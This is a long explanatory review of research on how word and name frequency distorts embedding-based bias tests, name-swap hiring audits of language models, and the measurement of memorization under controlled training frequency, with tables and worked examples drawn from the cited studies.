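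The third row controls only for the percentage of residents who are Black, and only the coefficients for implicit and explicit bias are still significant. The last row controls only for relative name frequency, the share of all mentions of the test's names that were of Black names, and none of the coefficients are still significant.

Van Loon and colleagues explain this by combining two earlier findings. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare words, whatever their meaning, therefore end up closer to negative words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so the test gives a high bias score even if nobody writes anything hostile.

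Suppose each vector had only two coordinates, the first for pleasantness and the second for frequency. Pleasant words are common, at (1, 1), and unpleasant words are rare, at (−1, −1). Two names have no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One is common, at (0, 1), and the other is rare, at (0, −1). The common name has a cosine of 0.71 with the pleasant words and −0.71 with the unpleasant ones, so its *s* is 1.41. The rare name's *s* is −1.41. The resulting *d* is 2, the highest possible score on the test, even though the corpus has no bias about either name.

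### How much the control explains

The case for the test as a measure of regional prejudice was weak before anyone added a control. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between areas. Three of the five coefficients also had the wrong sign, with higher-scoring areas having less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation.

The Black share of the population could explain the odd mixture of signs. The score tends to be low where many Black people live. The averages for implicit and explicit bias include Black respondents, who presumably show less anti-Black bias, so these averages would also be low there. The two surveys covered only white residents. If white residents express more resentment where more Black people live, the score would be low where resentment is high. Van Loon and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if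 it is right, the two results that seemed to support the test may partly reflect who visited the IAT website.

The phrase "explained away" fits some outcomes better than others. Controlling for name frequency removes about three-quarters of the coefficient for implicit bias and for racial resentment, but only slightly more than half for explicit bias. Name frequency and the standard controls each reduce the coefficient for segregation from −0.19 to −0.12. This reduced coefficient is significant with the standard controls but not with name frequency, probably because the standard controls account for more of the other variation in segregation and so make the estimate more precise.

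With 214 areas, the margin of error is roughly ±0.13, so the remaining coefficient of 0.10 for explicit bias is compatible with no link and with a link as strong as the original 0.23. The results therefore don't establish whether the embedding score adds anything to a simple count of names.

The regression also cannot establish the proposed mechanism. Name frequency and percent Black are closely related (one explains more than half of the variation in the other), and people may write differently about Black people in places where few Black people live. To show that frequency alone can change a score, researchers need text in which the words differ only in frequency.

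### Shuffling the text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens, into random order. This preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so any bias that remains after shuffling can't come from word associations.

They trained GloVe and word2vec, another common method, on five shuffled copies. They scored each of about 222,000 words by its average cosine with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", minus its average cosine with eight male words. With both methods, more frequent words scored as more male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words scored as female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec.

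In shuffled text, the most frequent words end up closer to "he" than to "she", probably because male words are more common. "He" appears 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. Shuffling makes the neighbors of any frequent word a random sample of the whole corpus, so all frequent words have nearly the same neighbors and get similar vectors.

The shuffling experiment is strong evidence that frequency alone can produce a bias score. It doesn't show how much of a score from ordinary text is spurious, because vectors reflect frequency more strongly than usual when the text has no real associations. The experiment also covered gender, not race, and didn't test whether rare names move toward unpleasant words. Nobody seems to have shuffled the tweets from the 214 areas, which would test van Loon and colleagues' explanation directly.

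A companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), changed the frequency of one word in text that was otherwise left in order. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word appeared only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while the count for "she" hardly changed. With GloVe, when "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler". They found the same effect in tests of ethnicity and wealth when they changed the frequency of "european" or "poor".

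These reversals required an extreme change. "He" is normally about three times as common as "she", and in the most altered corpus it was over 300 times rarer. But large differences in frequency do occur in tests that use names.

### Counting co-occurrences instead

Valentini and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use embeddings. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word *x* appears near a set of words *A* with how often it would if the two were unrelated:

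PMI(*x*, *A*) = log [*P*(*x*, *A*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*A*))]

Here *P*(*x*, *A*) is the probability of finding *x* within a few words of any word in *A*. The bias score is the PMI with female words minus the PMI with male words. *P*(*x*) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

bias(*x*) = log [*P*(*x* given *A*) / *P*(*x* given *B*)]

If "nurse" fills 200 of the 100,000 word positions near female words (0.2%) and 100 of the 200,000 near male words (0.05%), it is four times as likely to appear near a female word, and the score is log 4. Doubling the amount of text about men, written in the same way, would change the counts near male words to 200 in 400,000 and leave the score the same.

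On the shuffled text, this score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. It is noisy for rare words, which is a serious drawback for studying rare names. It also detects only direct co-occurrence, so it can miss a stereotype that writers express through synonyms.

Caliskan and colleagues preferred embeddings partly because raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results in pilot work. But *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) reports that the PMI score performed about as well as embeddings in comparisons of gender with occupations and first names. The PMI score also has a confidence interval, so a researcher can see when a word is too rare to judge.

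### Rare names in contextual models

Van Loon and colleagues support their mechanism by citing *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021), which examined 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. Like current models, these four early language models are contextual, meaning they compute a new vector for a word in each sentence.

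In English Wikipedia, the median white male name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black female name 1,566 times. BERT's vocabulary had a single token for 62% of white male names but only 8% of Black female names. BERT split the rest into smaller pieces.

The best-known result is that, among the names of non-white groups, rarer ones were closer to unpleasant words in BERT, with a Spearman correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This is much weaker support than it seems. Wolfe and Caliskan tried two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words on each of the four models:

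| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words of each kind | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8 words of each kind | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Only one of the eight correlations is large, and it disappears with the other word list. For gender, the pattern in BERT was reversed, with common female names more strongly associated with family (versus career) than rare ones were. Frequency affects bias scores in some contextual models, but not in a consistent direction.

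Wolfe and Caliskan also put each name into the same 1,000 sentences and measured how similar the name's vectors were from one sentence to another. In all four models, the vectors of rarer names changed less with the sentence, with correlations between frequency and similarity of −0.52 to −0.76.

They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model ties a name too closely to the few contexts where the name appeared in training. That interpretation relied on a second measurement, of how far each name's vector moved from its starting point across the model's layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports a bug in the code for that measurement. After fixing it, the team could no longer show a link with frequency. The models do seem to treat rare names differently, but the evidence no longer supports overfitting as the reason.

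### What applies to present models

Researchers still use the association test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job advertisements with two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, and gets values of *d* between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper treats these values as only indirect evidence about chat models, which are separate systems.

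Word vectors that all point in similar directions can also distort the scores. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words is 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, rescaled the vectors of seven older models so that they varied equally in all directions, then repeated ten standard tests on each model. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some biases grew while others shrank. Their correction doesn't target frequency, but earlier work found that the directions in which embeddings vary most partly encode it.

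Some findings hold up after controlling for frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) tested whether words with more masculine associations tend to be more abstract, using 12 models that range from older embeddings to frontier language models. For single words, the average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was −0.085, and −0.091 after controlling for frequency. It was also negative within each fifth of the frequency range. Frequency therefore doesn't explain the single-word association, though the association is tiny, at under 1% of the variation. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words accounted for about half of the association.

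The shuffling test doesn't transfer to chat models. Training a large model on shuffled text would be expensive, and the resulting model couldn't answer questions. Most bias tests of chat models also no longer depend on distances between vectors. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the older word-association tests as well as tests of the text that models write and the decisions they make. The artifact that van Loon and colleagues describe, in which rare words drift toward negative ones, may not affect a hiring recommendation. But the groups' names still differ in frequency. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where models choose between two names, popularity affects the choice more than race does, though less than gender or age.

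## Name-based bias audits and matched names

Bias audits of chat models usually examine a model's decisions about people. An auditor changes only the name in a résumé, loan application or request for advice, and compares the model's responses. If the model scores Black-associated names lower than white-associated ones, the auditor attributes the gap to race, since nothing else in the text changed.

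Social scientists developed this design to study people. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable résumés under different names, and white-associated names drew roughly 50% more callbacks than Black-associated ones. Other researchers later sent over 83,000 applications and found that employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

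Names also differ in how often they appeared in a language model's training data and in how many tokens they take up. Replacing Emily with Lakisha changes the frequency and often the token count along with the social association.

### Bearers, mentions and tokens

Names from different groups differ in frequency partly because of how auditors pick them. An audit needs names that clearly signal a group, and when almost everyone with a name belongs to a minority, the minority's size limits how many people can have it. Writers add a further imbalance by mentioning some groups' names more often than others, which is visible in Wolfe and Caliskan's name counts from Wikipedia.

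The number of people with a name is only a rough guide to how often the name appears in text, partly because some names have other meanings. The white-associated male names in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) include Hunter, Lane, Reed, Buddy and Rusty, which are also English words. Most of its Black-associated male names, such as Jaquan, Deonte and Trevon, have no other common use, but Roosevelt and Cornell do.

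Birth registers are also a poor guide to the names models use most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares the names models most often give to fictional characters with the most popular registered names. In English, Spanish and German, the top five names for characters and for births do not overlap. In French, Leo ranks first in both, but it accounts for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the registered births. These figures describe text written by models, so they are only indirect evidence about training text.

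A name's token count also roughly reflects how common the name is in text. Many developers build a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. A name gets its own token only if it is common enough in that sample.

Name length also matters. An and Rudinger (*Nichelle and Nancy*, 2023) found that Asian-associated first names averaged 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black-associated and 6.4 for Hispanic-associated names, and they suggest that this is why Asian-associated names are often single tokens. Tokenization also varies by model. BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy", so two names can match in token count in one model but not in another.

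### How auditors choose their names

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) chose the 25 most popular names for each gender, assuming that a model would have seen them often. They credit the Census Bureau but cite the Social Security Administration's list of baby names from the 2000s. Names that were equally popular with parents in that decade aren't necessarily equally common in text. The male list includes John, James and David, which appear throughout the Bible and centuries of later writing, while the female list includes Kayla, Brianna and Madison.

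The second experiment avoids this problem by adding "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each of 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey. Each name stays the same when the pronouns change, so its frequency and token count do too. With both sets of names, the models were on average more likely to hire women, and most models offered women lower pay. Name frequency therefore can't be the only cause of these gaps. The pronouns introduce a small confound, since few applicants list them and a model may associate listing them with a certain type of person. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also several generations old.

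Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, started with the 1,000 most frequent names for each group in voter files from six Southern states, then selected 40 per group for distinctiveness. To do this, Törnberg used an embedding model to score how much closer each name was to phrases such as "African American person" than to phrases for other groups.

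The first step sets a minimum popularity, but the second favors names that are rare outside the group. The final list compares John, Tom and Steve with Devonte, Antwan and Trevon, without matching the names on frequency or token count. The procedure also produced some odd choices, such as Rajesh and Arlene as Arab names.

Törnberg's results still give some evidence about how much name frequency could explain. The 19 models read short self-introductions and answered yes-or-no questions about the speaker. For each of the four minority groups, the models were on average 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to call the speaker self-disciplined than they were for white-named speakers. Rarity could produce this pattern, because white names are presumably the most common in text. It can't easily explain traits on which the minority groups moved in opposite directions. The models were more likely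 to attribute a science or engineering background to Asian-named speakers than to white-named ones, and less likely to attribute one to Hispanic-named speakers. All 19 models also rated Black-named and Arab-named speakers as more hireable than white-named ones.

Other audits exclude names below a minimum frequency. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reuses a list of 320 names that leaves out very rare ones. At least 90% of the people with each name belong to one group. A minimum removes the most obscure names, but among the remaining names, one group's can still be far more common than another's.

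*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 40 first names that Americans most consistently associate with a race in surveys. It gave the Black-associated names the surname Washington and the white-associated names the surname Becker. Washington is a common surname among Black Americans, but it is also the name of a president, a state and the capital city, so it must be far more frequent than Becker in any English corpus. Black-associated names still did worse in most scenarios. If rarity alone explained the gap, the surnames should have favored the Black-associated names, although the first names may have outweighed the surnames.

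Keita and colleagues tried to keep a few unusual names from representing a whole group. They gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities, drawing on 670 to 1,452 different full names per group and using no name on more than 12 résumés. This averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't remove a difference shared by the whole group. If Black-associated names are rarer in general, a sample of a thousand will also be rarer on average.

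### An early attempt to separate tokens from demographics

An and Rudinger grouped 686 names by race, gender and the number of tokens BERT's tokenizer produces for them (one, two or three). They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer shouldn't depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a given word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for 736 words, and the resulting rates formed each name's profile.

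They then tested whether a simple rule could identify which of two groups a profile came from. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. For BERT, it was right nearly every time in most comparisons. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token white women's names, and it also separated names of the same race and gender that had different token counts. The main exception was single-token Asian names, where it couldn't separate men's from women's. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

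Neither token count nor demographics alone could explain all the results. But the design doesn't control for name frequency. When An and Rudinger counted names in Wikipedia and a collection of books, single-token names were more frequent on average, so comparing one-token names with three-token names also compares common names with rare ones. Single-token names of different races may also differ in frequency. And a rule can separate two groups perfectly using a small but consistent difference, so its accuracy doesn't measure the size of the difference or show whom it harms.

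### Which names get a single token

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied this question at a much larger scale in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, using a method called NameTrace. They ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through the tokenizers of 12 models, which had eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

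Even these counts are generous, because a name counted as single-token if any of eight variants, differing in capitalization and spacing, was one token. By this standard, GPT-5's tokenizer has 13,575 single-token names, but only 6,769 are single tokens in the form names usually take in a sentence, capitalized and after a space.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared groups using 7,469 names, each shared by at least 100 voters and clearly associated with one race and gender. The table shows the share of these names that were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

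| | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a name being a single token while the others stay fixed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among names with the same gender association, length and number of voters, Black-associated names had 0.42 times the odds of white-associated names, Hispanic-associated names had 0.47 times, and Asian-associated names had 1.55 times. Male names had 3.36 times the odds of female names. If a white-associated name had a 50% chance of being a single token, a comparable Black-associated name would have about a 30% chance.

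The raw rates for Black-associated and white-associated names give an odds ratio of about 0.24, so the controls account for part of that gap. But the controls are based on how many voters have a name, while tokenizers are built from how often it appears in text. The simplest explanation for the remaining differences is that people write less about people with Black-associated names than about people with white-associated names that are equally common among voters, and less about women than about men. Florida's large Hispanic population may also make Hispanic-associated names look more common than they are in English text generally. The adjusted ratios may therefore mostly measure differences in text frequency that a voter file can't capture.

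### Matched pairs and the gaps that remain

Nayeem and Rafiei next asked whether a single-token name affects what a model computes about a person. They paired 200 single-token names with 200 names that the same tokenizers split into two or three pieces. Both names in a pair had the same race and gender associations. They scored possible pairs with this formula, where lower is better and Δ is the difference between the two names:

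score = |Δ log(voters)| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 (if the first letters differ)

Each share is the fraction of voters with a given name who belong to that name's main race and gender. If the logarithm is natural, one extra letter counts as much as a 28% difference in the number of voters. The researchers kept the best 25 pairs for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, which gave 200 pairs. They used 100 pairs to set up the measurement and tested it on the other 100.

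Each prompt described a candidate and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers read the model's probabilities for a short list of adjectives at a middle layer and combined them:

*S* = Σ *P*(adjective) × weight

For hiring, "competent" has a weight of 2.92 and "unreliable" has −2.50. For clinical assessment, words such as "worried" have positive weights because they indicate more concern about the patient. The table shows *S* for the single-token name minus *S* for the split name.

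| | Three-model average | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring: competence | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical: concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

The average gap is positive for all four tasks and within each of the eight demographic groups. But Qwen accounts for more than 90% of every average, and the gaps in the other two models are tiny.

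The last column matters more for anyone who uses the model. Just before the model produces a word, the hiring gap has reversed, and the split names have the advantage. The same was true of hiring in seven of the eight models in a larger comparison. The output doesn't support the conclusion that uncommon names hurt applicants, though a reader might draw it from the middle-layer figures alone.

Nayeem and Rafiei also edited the activations at the two names, pushing one toward the favorable adjectives and the other away from them. This shifted the model's later choice between the two candidates in nearly every pair. The result shows that the model can use this information, but it doesn't show that the natural difference between the names affects decisions, because the researchers imposed the difference they tested.

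The matching has the same weakness as the regression: Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in training. A name usually becomes a single token because it is common in text, so two names with the same number of voters but different token counts probably differ in training frequency, with the name that has fewer tokens usually appearing more often. The remaining gaps could therefore come from tokenization, training frequency or both. One of the eight models in the larger comparison was the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose training text is public, so researchers could count each name's mentions and match the pairs again.

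Auditors can also check whether an effect is specific to names by swapping other kinds of text. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, ran this check on ColBERTv2, a search model that scores how well documents match a query. Swapping names in a professional profile changed the score by 11% on average, while swapping invented strings changed it by 14% and swapping numbers changed it by 1.5%. The test used only five pairs of each kind, but it suggests that much of the response to a name could be a response to any unfamiliar string. Kong also found that letter patterns predicted a name's effect about as well as race and gender labels did. Spelling and social association are correlated, so this result can't show which one the model uses.

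### Popularity beside gender, age and race

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* includes popularity as a separate factor. Models chose between two first names to fill the blank in sentences such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion". The abstract mentions six models, but the paper lists only five, which gave 60,000 responses each, for a total of 300,000.

The order of the two names had the largest effect. The odds of choosing the first one were between 2.5 and 22 to 1, depending on the model. The researchers compared the other factors using a regression whose coefficients are changes in log-odds. Averaged over the five models, these are about 0.51 for gender (in favor of female names), 0.32 for age (in favor of names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s), 0.30 for popularity and 0.08 for race. Popular names had an advantage in every model. White-associated names had an advantage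 in three models and a slight disadvantage in the other two.

This doesn't establish that popularity matters more than race in general. Popularity here means the number of babies given the name, and every name was in the top 500 for its gender and decade. That cutoff excludes rare names and probably most distinctively Black names, which leaves less variation in race in the regression. The cutoff may also explain why token count made no visible difference, since popular names tend to have few tokens.

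In this task, popularity can also affect the answer directly, because the model has to produce a name and common names are more probable in almost any sentence. A model that scores a résumé doesn't have to produce the name, so a preference for popular names in this test may not carry over to hiring.

### When rarity causes the disparity

Applicants would still lose interviews if further work showed that a model treats them worse only because their names are rare in its training text. That harm would remain even if one objected that the audit had found a technical artifact rather than racial bias.

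In this invented example, the model recommends 60% of applicants with common names and 50% of those with rare names, whatever their race.

| | Share with common names | Share with rare names | Recommended for interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80% | 20% | 58% |
| Black applicants | 30% | 70% | 53% |

An audit that matched names on frequency would find no gap, while one that drew names in proportion to the real applicants would find a gap of five points. Both results would be correct, because the first audit tests whether race matters when names are equally familiar and the second measures who gets interviews. An employer who cited only the first would omit the result that affects applicants.

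US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, while disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention race but disadvantages one group without a sound justification. Salinas and colleagues argue that name audits are evidence of disparate impact because they measure the effect of names, not of race itself. They cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the company required a high school diploma for promotion, which disproportionately excluded Black employees, and couldn't show that a diploma was relevant to the job. How often an applicant's name appears in web text seems even harder to justify as a hiring criterion than a diploma.

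An and Rudinger make the same point about tokenization. They write that even if it were the main cause of unequal treatment, the fairness concern would remain, but the finding might suggest a technical fix.

The cause determines which fix could work and who else is affected. In the example, white applicants with rare names also lose ten points, so a remedy aimed only at racial stereotypes would miss them and leave the five-point gap in place. If the model instead reacts to the race that a name suggests, making the name more frequent in training might not help. Rare names can suggest race too. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred people's ethnicity as accurately from surnames missing from the 2010 census list as from surnames on it.

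Balancing the names in fine-tuning data may not be enough to remove a model's name bias. An and Rudinger replaced the names in BERT's fine-tuning data so that every race, gender and token count was equally represented, which made the data 16 times larger. The model still treated the groups differently, which suggests that most of the difference came from pretraining.

The argument that a disparity caused by a name's rarity is still a disparity applies only where the model's decisions differ between names, and recent audits have produced conflicting results on whether they do. Törnberg found that models favored minority names for hiring. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), in a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple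 tests.

Dialect can also signal a group. When Törnberg rewrote the same self-introductions in African American Vernacular English, all 19 models rated the speakers less hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. That dialect is presumably rarer in training text too, so frequency may contribute to this gap.

An employer can address both causes by removing names before a model reads the applications. This works only if nothing else in the application reveals the applicant's background, but the same paper on pain management cites evidence from nine open-weight models that the prose of anonymized résumés often reveals it.

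## Memorization measured under controlled training frequency

Researchers who study memorization often train their own models and decide how many copies of a text to include, whereas auditors can't change how often a name appeared in a model's training text. Memorization experiments can therefore separate the effect of repetition from other reasons a model might reproduce a text.

These other reasons matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. They treat extraction, getting a model to output text from its training data, as evidence that the model has encoded the text. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work fairly easily. A German court has found that ChatGPT contained a copy of some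 song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images.

A model can also output text that it never stored. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das et al., 2025) points out that any model that can count will reproduce a page listing the numbers from 1 to 1,000. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) notes that a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that exact sentence is in the training data. A test that mistakes such outputs for memorization is especially likely to make this mistake with popular entities.

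### Three ways to define memorization

Researchers often measure how well a model reproduces a string by the model's loss on that string, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token. A loss of 0.2 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 82% on average. Let *D* be the training data and *D*′ the same data without the string *s*. Training makes several passes over the data, called epochs, and *e* is the number completed so far.

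**Recollection** counts a string as memorized when the loss falls below a fixed threshold *τ*:

loss(*D*, *s*, *e*) < *τ*

Stricter versions require the model to output the next 50 tokens exactly.

**Counterfactual memorization** compares this loss with that of a second model, trained without the string for the same number of epochs:

[loss(*D*′, *s*, *e*) − loss(*D*, *s*, *e*)] / loss(*D*′, *s*, *e*)

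**Contextual memorization**, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced, uses the lowest loss that the second model reaches at any epoch:

[min loss(*D*′, *s*) − loss(*D*, *s*, *e*)] / min loss(*D*′, *s*)

For the last two measures, memorization begins when the score rises above zero. The table shows invented losses for a string that follows a common pattern and for an unusual one.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
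|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common string, included in training | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Common string, left out | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Odd string, included in training | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Odd string, left out | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

By the recollection measure, with a threshold of 0.2, the common string counts as memorized at epoch 2 and the odd string at epoch 4. The counterfactual measure reverses this order, with the odd string's loss falling below the second model's at epoch 2 (1.40 against 1.50) and the common string's at epoch 4. By the contextual measure, the odd string counts as memorized at epoch 3 and the common string at epoch 4. At epoch 4, the odd string scores about 0.88 on both the counterfactual and contextual measures, while the common string scores 0.58 and 0.50 respectively.

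The losses for the left-out strings rise at the end because the second model starts to overfit the strings it was trained on. Contextual memorization can't begin before counterfactual memorization, because the lowest loss the second model reaches can't be higher than its current loss.

### Frequent strings in an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues compared the three measures on strings from artificial languages, where they knew each string's exact probability. A grammar builds each string by replacing symbols step by step. In one language, for example, a symbol becomes "8 7" 95% of the time and "9 8 7" the other 5%. Strings made from the likely replacements appear repeatedly.

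The researchers chose three strings of decreasing frequency. For each string, they trained Mistral-7B, an open model that already had general pretraining, once with the string at its usual frequency and once without it. By the recollection measure, with a threshold of 0.2, memorization began at epoch 6 for the most frequent string, epoch 10 for the next and epoch 12 for the rarest. The counterfactual and contextual measures put the rarest string first and the most frequent last.

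The order reverses because the frequent string consists of common patterns that also appear in many other strings. A model trained without the string can therefore learn to predict it well, and its loss on the string gets very low. The model trained with the string has to reach an even lower loss before any memorization is counted under either measure. A model trained without the rare string never gets good at predicting it, so even a modest improvement from training on that string counts as memorization.

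The grammar in this experiment made the same strings both frequent and predictable, and the reversal comes from their predictability, so the experiment doesn't show that extra copies of a text delay its memorization. A phone number copied onto a thousand spam pages is frequent but impossible to predict from other text, so more copies of it should raise all three scores.

The measures also gave conflicting results for larger groups of strings. The recollection measure showed more memorization of the most frequent tenth of the strings than of the least frequent tenth, but the other two measures showed little difference. When the researchers enlarged the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, recollection rose while the other two measures fell. The fixed threshold was also a problem, because at the point where the model had learned each language best, a threshold of 0.2 classified no strings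 as memorized in a highly varied language and nearly all of them in a repetitive one.

The order depends on the language, and the paper reports an exception to the reversal. The measures also gave different starting points for memorization in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. To avoid retraining a model for every string in the larger comparisons, the researchers estimated the contextual threshold from unseen strings of the same frequency. They assumed that frequency largely determines how learnable a string is, and they list this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is awkward because the study examines the effects of frequency.

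### Leaving out one copy or all of them

Counterfactual scores also depend on how "without the string" is defined. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues introduced the measure for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A document's score was the average next-token accuracy on that document among models that had seen it, minus the average among models that had not.

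An announcement printed in capital letters scored 0.65, a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04. Scores tended to be lower for documents with more near-duplicates, because a model trained without one copy had usually been trained on others. A poem that appears on a thousand web pages could therefore score close to zero even if every model can reproduce it.

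Ghosh and colleagues left out every copy of a string, so their version would give the poem a high score. The one-copy version suits someone who wants to know whether a particular page exposed their details, but it would be misleading in a copyright case about the poem. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt, simple recollection would be closer to what matters, because frequent copying doesn't make a work less extractable.

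### A cheaper correction for common names

Retraining a commercial model without each disputed text is out of the question. Tiwari and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the finished model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an ending *s* after an opening *p* is

*P*(*s* given *p*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*p* given *s*) / *P*(*p*)

The left side can be large simply because *s* is common everywhere, so the researchers also require the ratio *P*(*s* given *p*) / *P*(*s*) to be large. They estimate *P*(*s*) by giving the model 5,000 random passages and averaging the probability that each one continues with *s*.

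The new test was applied to Meta's OPT and Llama models, using passages from their training data. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would normally count as memorized failed it. The failure rate was highest for sequences that ended in the name of a person, place or organization. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

These figures depend on the researchers' cutoff for the ratio, which they set using easily predicted text. Some of the scores are also hard to believe. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scores 3.0, which would mean that its opening made the ending only three times as likely as a random passage did. Jaworski was a Watergate prosecutor, and few random passages lead up to his name. In a separate check on 50 sequences in a small model, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization,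 so it seems to measure something similar.

The correction discounts endings that are common everywhere, but not endings that follow from the opening by a general rule. For example, "1, 2, 3" makes "4, 5, 6" far more likely than a random passage does, so a model that can count would still be classified as having memorized the sequence.

### Assigning repetition at random

Choosing at random how often each text appears separates repetition from predictability more reliably. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of one billion and eight billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing training documents that already matched these texts. Because the counts were random, texts with 64 copies were no more predictable before training,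 on average, than texts with none.

The models memorized a text better when the training data contained more copies of it, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed any memorization of them.

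The number of copies needed to detect memorization depended on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was measurably lower after four copies, but word-for-word reproduction increased only after 16.

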